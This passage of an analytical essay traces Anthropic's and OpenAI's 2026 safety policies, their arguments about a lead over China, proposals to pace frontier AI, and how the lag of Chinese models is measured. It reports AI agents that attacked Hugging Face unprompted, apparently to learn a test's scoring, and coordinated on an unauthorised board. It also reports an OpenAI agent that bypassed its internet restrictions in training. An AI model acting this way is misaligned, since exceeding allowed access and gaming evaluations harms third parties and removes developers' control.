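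Futurism called the argument about competitors a "spurious justification" for giving up a central commitment, because Anthropic could have gone on leading by example until the political climate changed. This objection is strong when setting an example does a company little harm. But a pause would badly set back a company that is level with its rivals, and nobody knows whether they would pause too or take its customers. Mowshowitz made the objection more precise by limiting it to the time when Anthropic is ahead. He wrote, borrowing a judgement from Peter Wildeford, that if Anthropic does not meet its own recommendations even then, its experiment in voluntary self-government has largely failed. The appendix covers that case on paper, but Mowshowitz saw nothing in the new policy that was likely to bind the company in any important way.

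Some of the new duties are stricter than the old ones. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and admit when its models pose a high risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are equally risky. The 2023 policy did not let Anthropic justify a model by pointing to the dangers of others. The new policy does, but if the comparison plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic must also describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, even if the policy did not require it. This was already true, and it gives outsiders no commitment to hold the company to.

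### The dispute with the Department of War

The new policy came out the same week that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until Friday to lift Anthropic's restrictions on military use of Claude or lose a $200 million contract. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*, officials also warned that they could declare the company a supply chain risk, or gain more control over its products through the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry.

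Duffy and Eadicicco reported, citing a source familiar with the meeting, that Anthropic would not drop its limits on AI-controlled weapons or mass surveillance of American citizens. It thought that AI was too unreliable to operate weapons and that no law yet covered the surveillance AI made possible. Anthropic kept both limits, and the department later declared it a supply-chain risk.

Futurism found the timing of the policy change suspicious, while CNN's reporters thought it unclear whether the change was connected to the ultimatum. The evidence for a connection is weak. The Pentagon wanted freedom to use Claude and did not object to Anthropic's promise to pause training, so dropping that promise did not meet any of Hegseth's demands. Amodei had also complained in January, before the ultimatum, that the company's voluntary rules had repeatedly turned out too rigid.

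The January essay also gave a basis for Anthropic's limits on military use. In it, Amodei ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the entity most likely to seize power with AI. He put democracies with strong AI second, ahead of other authoritarian countries with large data centres and of AI companies. He wanted democracies to use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", which ruled out mass surveillance at home. He was less categorical about autonomous weapons, which he thought Ukraine and Taiwan might need, but he asked for great caution and safeguards before anyone relied on them.

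The government also had a serious argument, which was that voters choose the officials who command the armed forces and had not chosen Anthropic. A supplier that decides which lawful operations its product may support exercises a kind of power that Amodei himself had called dangerous in 2024. Three months after the ultimatum, Anthropic wrote in its paper on China that responsibility for the rules of AI "should rest with democratically elected governments".

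The two positions are consistent only if "democratic" means more than "elected". Amodei gave the word a fuller meaning in June, when he proposed that autonomous weapons should have to respond to court orders and legislation as well as to military command, and that a court or legal panel might control the off switch. He wanted Congress to ban the use of these weapons against Americans and to stop agencies from buying citizens' data in bulk for surveillance. On this view, Anthropic's refusal was a stopgap until such laws were in place. This view also weakens the simple argument for a democratic lead. If a democracy is safer than an autocracy because courts and legislatures restrain it, then an American lead is safer only to the extent that those restraints hold, and Amodei had written in January that they were already eroding in some democracies.

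The dispute also put two reasons in conflict that usually support the same decision. If keeping the American military ahead of China's had overridden everything else, Anthropic would have had little ground for refusing the Pentagon. It accepted a government penalty to keep a limit that the race with China does not require, which is good evidence that the company meant the limit but no evidence about the race.

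### Two pictures of 2028

Anthropic's paper on China, *2028*, published on 14 May, described two ways the next two years might go. In the first, Washington closes the gaps in its export controls, stops Chinese labs from copying American models by distillation, and promotes American AI abroad. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, and democracies use that time to set the rules. In the second, Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese systems running on Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread, especially in poorer countries.

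Anthropic gave two reasons why a large lead should help safety:

- In a close race, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to impose rules for fear of falling behind.
- American influence over safety in China would be greatest while the United States was far ahead.

Its evidence was about Chinese labs' practices. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations. In US government tests, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These are good reasons to worry about a world in which Chinese labs set the standard, but they do not show that American labs become more careful when China is further behind.

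Anthropic's February policy suggests that the effect would be limited. The competitors Kaplan worried about include American ones, and in the favourable scenario several labs share the frontier, all in the United States. A two-year lead over China would remove one source of pressure, but the labs would still be racing one another. Under the appendix as it stands, Anthropic would not have to delay anything.

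The favourable scenario is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's buffer. Using a lead to take more care shrinks it, at least for a while, yet in Anthropic's scenario the lead is still growing in 2028. Both could hold if chip controls held China back so firmly that America gained ground even while taking more care, but Anthropic did not make that argument. The range of 12 to 24 months still shows how large a lead the company was aiming for. Anthropic did not say whether American developers should slow down once they have that lead. It proposed no new safety duties for them and did not discuss how an American government might abuse the technology, three months after its own clash with the US government.

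OpenAI shared one of the paper's complaints. Anthropic noted that OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had all publicly condemned distillation attacks. But a company can object to copying for purely commercial reasons, and doing so doesn't commit it to any view on how fast to build its next model. Altman's reply to The New Yorker that spring, about his reported warning on China, concerned events in 2017. Neither statement made OpenAI's own restraint depend on a lead over China.

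### Binding tests and a coalition

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* covered the whole programme again and added a proposal that the May paper lacked, a law modelled on American aviation safety. Outside experts would test the most powerful models before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a model if the results showed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and report serious incidents promptly.

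Amodei explained why he had not asked for this before. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have forced companies to do pointless work and missed the real risks. Anthropic had therefore backed laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results. He changed his mind mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to selected partners in April. It could find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself, and with its help Firefox's makers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. This evidence predated his new position, and he cited it at the time. It came from Anthropic's own product, but outsiders could partly check it through the partners' results.

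The proposal addresses the problem behind the February policy, which is that a company that pauses alone may lose ground to careless rivals. A law binding every American developer would remove that fear within the country. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* had reported in February that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both thought no company could slow down without regulation. Amodei was now asking for that regulation. Anthropic published its own legislative proposal alongside his essay and said it planned to put substantial money behind it. Because the law would also apply to Claude, the request burdens Anthropic more than its calls for export controls do, though a company that already runs the required tests would find them less of a burden than a newcomer would.

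To address the remaining competition between countries, Amodei proposed a more detailed version of his 2024 entente. Its members would control the supply of chips, coordinate their safety rules and defend one another against hostile AI. He added a requirement that all members, including any less friendly countries that joined later, reject AI-powered repression and accept limits on their own governments. He thought a country three years behind another in AI might be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen fighting Marines from the Second World War.

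Amodei attached no condition about China to the government's power to block a model. Taken literally, this would let a regulator hold back an American system even if a Chinese rival were about to overtake it. That goes further than anything in the January essay, which called for democracies to slow down only as far as their lead allowed. He did not say whether officials should consider the lead when deciding whether to block a model. He expected that the rules might have to become much stricter, perhaps relatively soon, if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

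## Calls to slow down, within the limits of the lead, September to December 2026

Amodei's June proposal would have let a regulator block a dangerous American model, but he did not say whether the regulator should consider how close China was. In September he asked the whole industry to slow down, but said democracies could slow only by as much as they led. OpenAI's chief executive agreed about slowing down, but the American president disagreed. By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported holding back some of their own work.

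### The evidence Amodei gave

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked developers to keep training models but improve them more slowly, so that safety work could keep up. In January he had hoped for "a slight moderation" and had ruled out a substantial slowdown. Now he wanted an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability.

He wrote that two things had convinced him. One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Banyan Hill's *This AI Insider Is Sounding the Alarm* pointed out that no model was yet designing its successor unaided. But Amodei thought that the process, left unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

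The other was an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attackers were AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, whose hacking skills OpenAI had been testing. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. METR, the evaluation group formerly called ARC Evals, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. METR thought the attack was mostly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring worked.

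The damage was small, but Amodei argued that a more capable swarm that strayed as far from its makers' intentions could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also warned other developers not to dismiss the attack as one company's failure, since Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

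Outsiders could check the evidence about Hugging Face, because METR had published its findings 17 days before the essay. The claim about faster progress rested largely on the labs' own accounts. It gained some outside support in November, when Anthropic let METR review its internal data and interview its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought help from AI was much of the reason. Amodei offered the forecast of 6 to 12 months as a worry and did not derive it from either piece of evidence.

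### Three steps and a limit

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators such as METR lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
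2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would be legally difficult and need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The limit applies to the second step. Amodei wrote that if democracies slowed by more than American companies' lead over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party, Chinese projects that had not slowed "will pull ahead". He therefore wanted the lead to be as large as possible, to give democracies "breathing room", a phrase he had also used in his 2023 Senate testimony.

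The rule sets a maximum but leaves open how much of the lead to use. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, described asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and she inferred from their policies that the real one was "the larger, the better". On that view, the US would never have enough of a lead to slow down. Qian thought the obstacle was partly psychological, since people kept describing China as catching up even though evaluations had consistently shown Chinese models behind over the past year.

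Amodei's own figures expose a bigger problem. He wanted to gain a year or two. In November he wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, America could not gain two years under his rule, and could gain even one only by using up its entire lead. To gain more, it would have to widen the lead first or persuade China to slow down too. (One estimate, in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, is that a slowdown would cost less of the lead than many people think, because Chinese labs learn from American models.)

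The second step would make China harder to persuade. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argued that Beijing would not accept an agreement that left it permanently in second place, and that Washington would need to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. A policy of keeping the lead as large as possible would leave China in second place. Amodei could reply that pressure on chips would bring China to negotiate, but America would then have to offer to give up part of its lead at some point.

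### Two claims about the past

Amodei wrote that slowing AI had "made little sense" in 2023. Models at the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant extent, so he doubted developers would have known what to do with the extra time. He compared a slowdown at that stage to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

His conduct at the time was consistent with this. According to Banyan Hill, he declined to sign the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. Anthropic's staff also thought the models of the time were not dangerous enough to require one. The reason he now gives is less consistent with the older documents. Anthropic had kept the first Claude for safety research in 2022, and in March 2023 it listed safety methods that worked only on large models, so it had useful work to do on those models. Safety researchers had told Scott Alexander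 much the same.

In his July 2023 testimony, Amodei had accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially. In 2026 he counted time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down, and it would have been a benefit in 2023 too. Nothing in the testimony suggests that he thought a slowdown made little sense, although he was discussing one caused by rules rather than a pause for its own sake. He links to the testimony in the essay as proof that Anthropic has long supported regulation.

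Amodei also wrote that he and Anthropic's other founders had grappled with AI's risks and benefits "since the beginning of Anthropic". He then said that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or put the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Together, the two sentences suggest that the founders were already weighing the danger from authoritarian states in 2021.

The record supports only the part about risks and benefits. *Core views on AI safety* does not mention authoritarian governments, and the first public statement of the argument was Amodei's July 2023 testimony, more than two years after Anthropic introduced itself. The founders may have discussed it privately. Several of them worked at OpenAI in 2017, when Altman was reportedly warning officials about China. Amodei may also have meant the second sentence to describe the choice today.

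His next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), gives some reason to prefer that milder reading. It tells the story of the founding at greater length, from his start as a biologist, through his early work on AI risk in 2016, to the idea that one careful company could improve the whole industry. Authoritarian states are not part of that story and appear only when he explains why he opposes a pause now.

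### OpenAI agrees, Trump refuses

On the day the essay came out, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. The heads of xAI and Google DeepMind agreed too, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spoken against slowing down two days before the essay came out.

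Altman's reasons differed from Amodei's. In a post on 14 September, he warned that humanity could lose control of the future to AI, and that one person, company or country could use a very powerful AI to impose its view of the world on everyone else. He called for federal safety requirements but said companies should not wait for them. He also wanted developers to write a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system will stay under control, before the most advanced training runs as well as before release (Attack of the Fanboy's *Sam Altman Warns AI Could 'Lose Control' or Concentrate Power*).

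The danger of one power dominating everyone resembles the "AGI dictatorship" that OpenAI's founders feared in the company's early years. It fits badly with Altman's 2024 article, which described only two futures, one led by America and its allies and one led by authoritarians, because a single dominant country could also be a democracy. Later in September, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that a small number of companies or countries should not hold the power of advanced AI, as The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reported. China has a permanent seat on the council, so the audience may explain part of the difference.

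Trump rejected the idea. He said that America was ahead of China and had to stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Participants in *ModelTalk*, a ChinaTalk podcast on AI and China, said he had called the whole thing a conspiracy. His argument about the lead was a blunter form of the one Altman and Amodei had been giving Washington since 2023. He hardly needed persuading, since he had made AI dominance official policy in January 2025. But the companies had spent three years telling officials how much depended on the lead, so they were poorly placed to object when he refused to risk it.

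His administration did take some steps. By Parekh's account, it had taken Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June. Late in September the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Trump also signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors with six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes the accord, which is not legally binding. Amodei later welcomed the hotline and said the accord recommended steps like his own.

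The Global Times, a newspaper under the Chinese Communist Party, called the proposal in Amodei's essay an attempt to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies." Alberto, who quoted it in his newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thought Amodei mostly honest. The charge about technological barriers is fair, since Amodei said he wanted to hold China back by restricting its access to technology, but the one about regulation is hard to sustain because the proposed rules would bind American companies first.

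### The two statements of 30 November

Amodei published the second part of his essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and gave as reasons that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that he believed developers could build it safely. He added to the third reason, in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

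That aside goes further than Anthropic's February policy, which does not promise to delay a model when a careless competitor is close behind. Amodei made no exception for competitors, but he would first have to conclude that nobody could build AI safely, which is much harder to establish than that one model is dangerous. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi found no explanation of why Amodei believed safe AI was possible, or of how he would discover that he was wrong. thezvi also wanted him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every country joined it, which would show whether China was his decisive objection or whether his other two objections would be enough.

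Amodei also admitted more plainly than before that Anthropic's strategy has conflicting effects. The race to the top works better when Anthropic leads, he wrote, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". As an example of the benefit, he said that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is better evidence than Anthropic offered in 2024, though it comes from Amodei alone. thezvi liked it, but noted that candidates eager to fit in might exaggerate how much the practice had mattered to them.

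Most of the essay is an outline for a federal law with five parts:

1. Companies would assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
2. Government agencies, or outsiders they license, would test models and could block dangerous ones.
3. Evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build its successors. An agency could lengthen the wait.
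5. Nobody could train or deploy models beyond set levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei preferred this to a cap on compute.

The wait in the fourth part would delay developers by less than its length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers work 1.5 times as fast with the old model as they would unaided, and twice as fast with the new one. Over a 90-day wait, they would do 135 days' worth of unaided work instead of 180. Once they could use the new model, they would make up the missing 45 in about 22 days, which is how long the rule would delay them. The delay would grow with the new model's advantage, so the rule would slow developers most when AI was speeding up its own development most.

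According to thezvi's summary, Amodei argued that America had other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. He backed three bills on chip controls. In September he had presented the lead mainly as a limit on slowing down, but now he also used it to reassure people that there was room to slow down.

A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that the most advanced AI should not exceed human abilities by more than a certain margin, which could grow as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. They argued that even a system that shared human values perfectly might be beyond human control if people could not come close to understanding it. OpenAI, they wrote, would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. In 2023 OpenAI had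 written that it was neither possible nor desirable for society to stop the development of AGI forever. The two statements are compatible, because one is about AGI and the other about something more powerful, but OpenAI had not previously come so close to saying in public that it might never build superintelligence.

| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons to keep building | AI's benefits, keeping authoritarian states from being first, a belief that safe AI is possible | Science, new businesses, national security, human empowerment |
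| What would slow developers | Safety thresholds, and a wait before new models help build the next | Safety thresholds, and a limit on how far AI may exceed people |
| Who would enforce it | Congress and a government agency | Nobody named; developers would share standards |
| Role of China | Main reason against a pause | Not mentioned |

Altman and Brockman still gave a national reason in general terms, saying that countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems for their security and competitiveness. But they made restraint depend on rivals accepting the same standards, rather than on an American lead, so that careful companies would not be at a disadvantage.

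They proposed setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives to the words that actually come next, so a model that typically gives the right word one chance in ten has a perplexity of 10. To pass the first threshold, developers would have to show that people could still monitor what a model was doing.

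According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that labs would struggle to compare their perplexity figures and that the measure does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code that outsiders cannot check. Its leaders did not say where the first limit should lie, who would verify it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They also did not define a role for governments, although Altman had asked for federal rules in September. Altman acknowledged on X that the proposal was "a high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

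### What the companies held back

Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pre-training its next flagship model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns its general abilities from large amounts of data. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had caused the delay. He said he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

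Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. It would usually be a larger share of a lead over OpenAI, since Amodei thought American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from work on capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, with more than 100 others to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued and would make up part of the lost time.

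Anthropic also adopted a much shorter version of the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wanted Congress to impose. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic's staff will not use it for research on more capable models, though they may use it for safety and security work. Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work.

Outsiders can't verify much of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, in Tech Trenches, objected that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. It also pointed out that Anthropic had told investors in its 26 October stock-market filing that it had recently decided to delay a new model by more than a month. When Anthropic presented the same delay five weeks later as a new act of leadership, it somewhat overstated what was new. But the filing also makes the delay more credible, because a company risks legal trouble if it misleads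 investors, and the critic accepted that Anthropic had moved something. The delay did not affect Anthropic's existing products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and two more models on 9 November.

OpenAI's pause was broader than Anthropic's delay, but it followed a failure. In late September the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, which Altman and Brockman said came "at a real competitive cost". *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reported that an agent had bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training on 20 September. Brockman later said that OpenAI had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security (Business Today, *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).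 The company gave up time and output, but a developer that has just lost control of its agents has strong reasons to stop whatever it believes about pacing. No emergency forced Anthropic's delay, so it is better evidence that a company acted on its stated reason.

### Why the doubts remain

This change came with better evidence than any earlier change in either company's reasons. Amodei named the two events that had changed his mind, both happened before he changed his position, and an outside group had investigated one and later supported the other. He also asked for laws that would bind Anthropic, and the company accepted a delay. Anthropic offered only a hypothesis when it moved to the frontier in 2024, and Altman's 2024 article on democratic AI did not discuss any Chinese models. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, comes closest, but its main evidence was Anthropic's own product.

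The Hugging Face attack and the faster pace of research are reasons to slow down, but neither bears on whether a Chinese lead would be so dangerous that democracies must stop slowing down once their own lead is gone. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that America could not simply stop while China continued, but thought Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead was "more asserted than demonstrated".

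The political climate is another possible cause. A public letter on pacing had appeared at the end of July, and by early September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The writer Jasmine Sun described in *ModelTalk* how AI safety campaigners were joining forces with a public already angry about data centres. So Amodei's essay followed new evidence and a change in public mood that came at about the same time. He kept his position after the president rejected it, and asked for more, which counts against the idea that he was trying to please the government. He could still have been following public opinion, which was moving towards his position.

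Some critics think Anthropic is protecting its position as a leading company. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported the charge but judged that Amodei and Clark were not faking their fears. A Blaze Media opinion article, *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), repeated the point that large firms can bear the cost of rules more easily than newcomers. It also recalled the exaggerated fears about GPT-2, which OpenAI had withheld while Amodei was its research director. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Amodei was responding in 2026 to an attack that had already happened, while OpenAI's 2019 warning was about possible harms.

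Dave Karpf, who has long written about the manifestos of technology executives, granted that Amodei's worry was probably genuine. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objected that the company winning the race should not be the one to set the pace. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei had not been concerned enough to delay the stock market listing. Karpf also rejected Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, because the threat of serious government penalties backs bank supervisors. Amodei's November outline partly meets this objection, since it would put evaluators on a legal footing and let an agency block models. The objection still applies to the voluntary version. thezvi reported that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was giving evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because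 both had trade secrets to protect.

Others think Amodei asked for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that AI safety experts think his plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The law Amodei wants will depend on the next Congress, in which Democrats take control of both houses in January. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) noted on the morning of 3 December that Huang, who has disagreed with Amodei all year about China, was due before the Senate Banking Committee that day.

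## Did evidence of Chinese progress come before the rhetoric?

Under Amodei's rule, democracies may slow down only by as much as they lead. It therefore matters how large the lead is, and whether the companies knew its size when they began to cite it. Altman reportedly warned officials about China in 2017, and Amodei warned the Senate about adversaries in 2023. DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that seemed to confirm their warnings, came out in January 2025. The table lists the main statements next to what an outsider could have known about Chinese AI at the time.

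| Date | What the companies said | Public evidence at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Altman privately tells officials of a Chinese AGI project | A national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 |
| October 2022 | Neither company yet argues in public that democracies must lead | The US government restricts sales of advanced chips to China |
| May and July 2023 | Altman and Amodei give the Senate short versions of the argument | A few small Chinese open models, and chatbots that a witness at the July hearing calls copycats |
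| July 2024 | Altman sees "no third option" between democratic and authoritarian AI | Cheap open models, including DeepSeek V2 (May) and Alibaba's Qwen2 (June) |
| October 2024 | Amodei proposes the entente | Qwen2.5 (September), still behind the best American models |
| January to March 2025 | Amodei defends export controls; both companies send Washington their requests | DeepSeek V3 (December) and R1 (January), the latter about level with OpenAI's o1 |
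| December 2025 | Chhabra asks how to keep China behind for as long as possible | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (November), the best Chinese model but behind the American ones |
| May 2026 | Anthropic publishes *2028* | A US government test puts DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind |
| September 2026 | Amodei asks developers to slow down, within the limits of the lead | Moonshot's Kimi K3 (July), between one and six months behind, depending on the method |
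| November 2026 | Amodei thinks the lead allows reasonable precautions; Altman and Brockman do not mention China | Most estimates at six to seven months |

A few small Chinese open models, such as ChatGLM-6B, were already available when Altman and Amodei testified in 2023, but the better-known families came later. Alibaba released its first Qwen models that August, and the start-ups 01.AI and DeepSeek released their first models in November. DeepSeek V2 attracted attention in 2024 mainly because it was cheap to run. In an interview with ChinaTalk soon after R1 came out, Amodei said DeepSeek's new releases were the first time a Chinese company had produced a strong model. By his account, Chinese ability at the frontier became visible after his testimony and his essay on the entente.

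### Three explanations for the early warnings

The least flattering explanation is that the companies already had their argument and used DeepSeek to confirm it. The dates fit this explanation, since OpenAI published its economic blueprint a week before R1 and Amodei had called for tighter export controls weeks earlier, though V3 was probably public by then. OpenAI's evidence also had a weakness that Qian finds throughout the American debate, where people mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. Altman's 2024 article relied on ambitions from 2017, and OpenAI's October 2025 letter to the White House relied on electricity.

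Still, Altman and Amodei deserve some credit if their warnings about China came true. In July 2023 Stuart Russell told senators that Americans had slightly overstated the Chinese threat, and 18 months later the Chinese model R1 was close to the best American one. But neither Altman nor Amodei had publicly predicted when Chinese models would get close or how close they would get, so it is hard to say how much R1 confirmed their warnings.

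Amodei offered another explanation in the ChinaTalk interview, that Anthropic knew more than the public did. He said it had regarded DeepSeek as probably the most capable Chinese developer "for over a year", and that he had long thought it very important to keep America ahead of China but "this is just the first time I'm talking about it". His account implies that Anthropic had been watching DeepSeek since about the beginning of 2024. That can explain the October 2024 essay but not the 2023 testimony, because Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in the same month that Amodei testified.

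Anthropic's engineers did know early about a weakness in the US export rules. The 2022 rules restricted chips that combined high computing power with fast data exchange between chips. Nvidia then sold China the H800, which complied by exchanging data more slowly. Amodei said in an interview that Anthropic noticed quite early that developers could train models in ways that got around the slower speed. Few outsiders would have noticed this so soon. Washington closed the loophole in 2023, but DeepSeek reportedly had H800s by then. Yet Amodei did not mention DeepSeek in his October 2024 essay, and in the interview he did not say what Anthropic had seen that worried it.

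He also said that much of Anthropic's thinking behind the Responsible Scaling Policy had concerned competition with China and the security of its labs. The 2023 policy plans for state-backed thieves but names no country, and he gave this explanation 16 months after the policy came out.

Inside knowledge should sometimes have made the companies less worried about Chinese progress than the public was. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before any partner could, according to scaling01's blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Anyone who compared Chinese models only with the American models on sale would have underestimated the gap.

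Finally, the argument may never have depended on how good Chinese models were at the time. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the critical period would come in 2026 or 2027, or at the latest 2030. He accepted that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but called that almost irrelevant. On this view, a warning in 2023 needed evidence about the chips China might have a few years later, and the October 2022 controls show that the US government was already worried about those chips.

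This is the best explanation of Amodei's 2023 testimony, which discussed the chip supply chain but not Chinese models. It fits Altman's 2024 article less well, because he wrote as though the danger were already pressing. It also depends on what China is trying to do. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI, but wanted to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care, education and other sectors. Anthropic could reply that aims change and that the Chinese military is already buying AI. But warnings about the future are forecasts, and they should be revised when the evidence about chips changes.

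### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers usually measure how far Chinese models lag by combining each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, into one score. They then find when an American model first reached the score of the best Chinese one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

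Small choices in measurement can change the estimated lag a great deal. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and it scored 145.1. OpenAI's o4-mini and o3, both released on 16 April 2025, scored 144.9 and 146.8, so Kimi was a little under seven months behind. But OpenAI had announced o3 on 20 December 2024, and the lag from that date is ten and a half months. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi is 142.8 to 147.0, which gives a lag of anywhere from about four months to more than seven.

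On 1 May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. The estimate used 16 benchmarks, 35 models and a method from educational testing that treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. The method assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), and CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to all the results. On this scale, GPT-5.5, the best American model CAISI tested, would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

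DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months. CAISI's estimate differed because it used different tests. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, and some were not public. On GPQA, a well-known set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, they scored 44 and 78 percent. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so private tests are a better guide to general ability.

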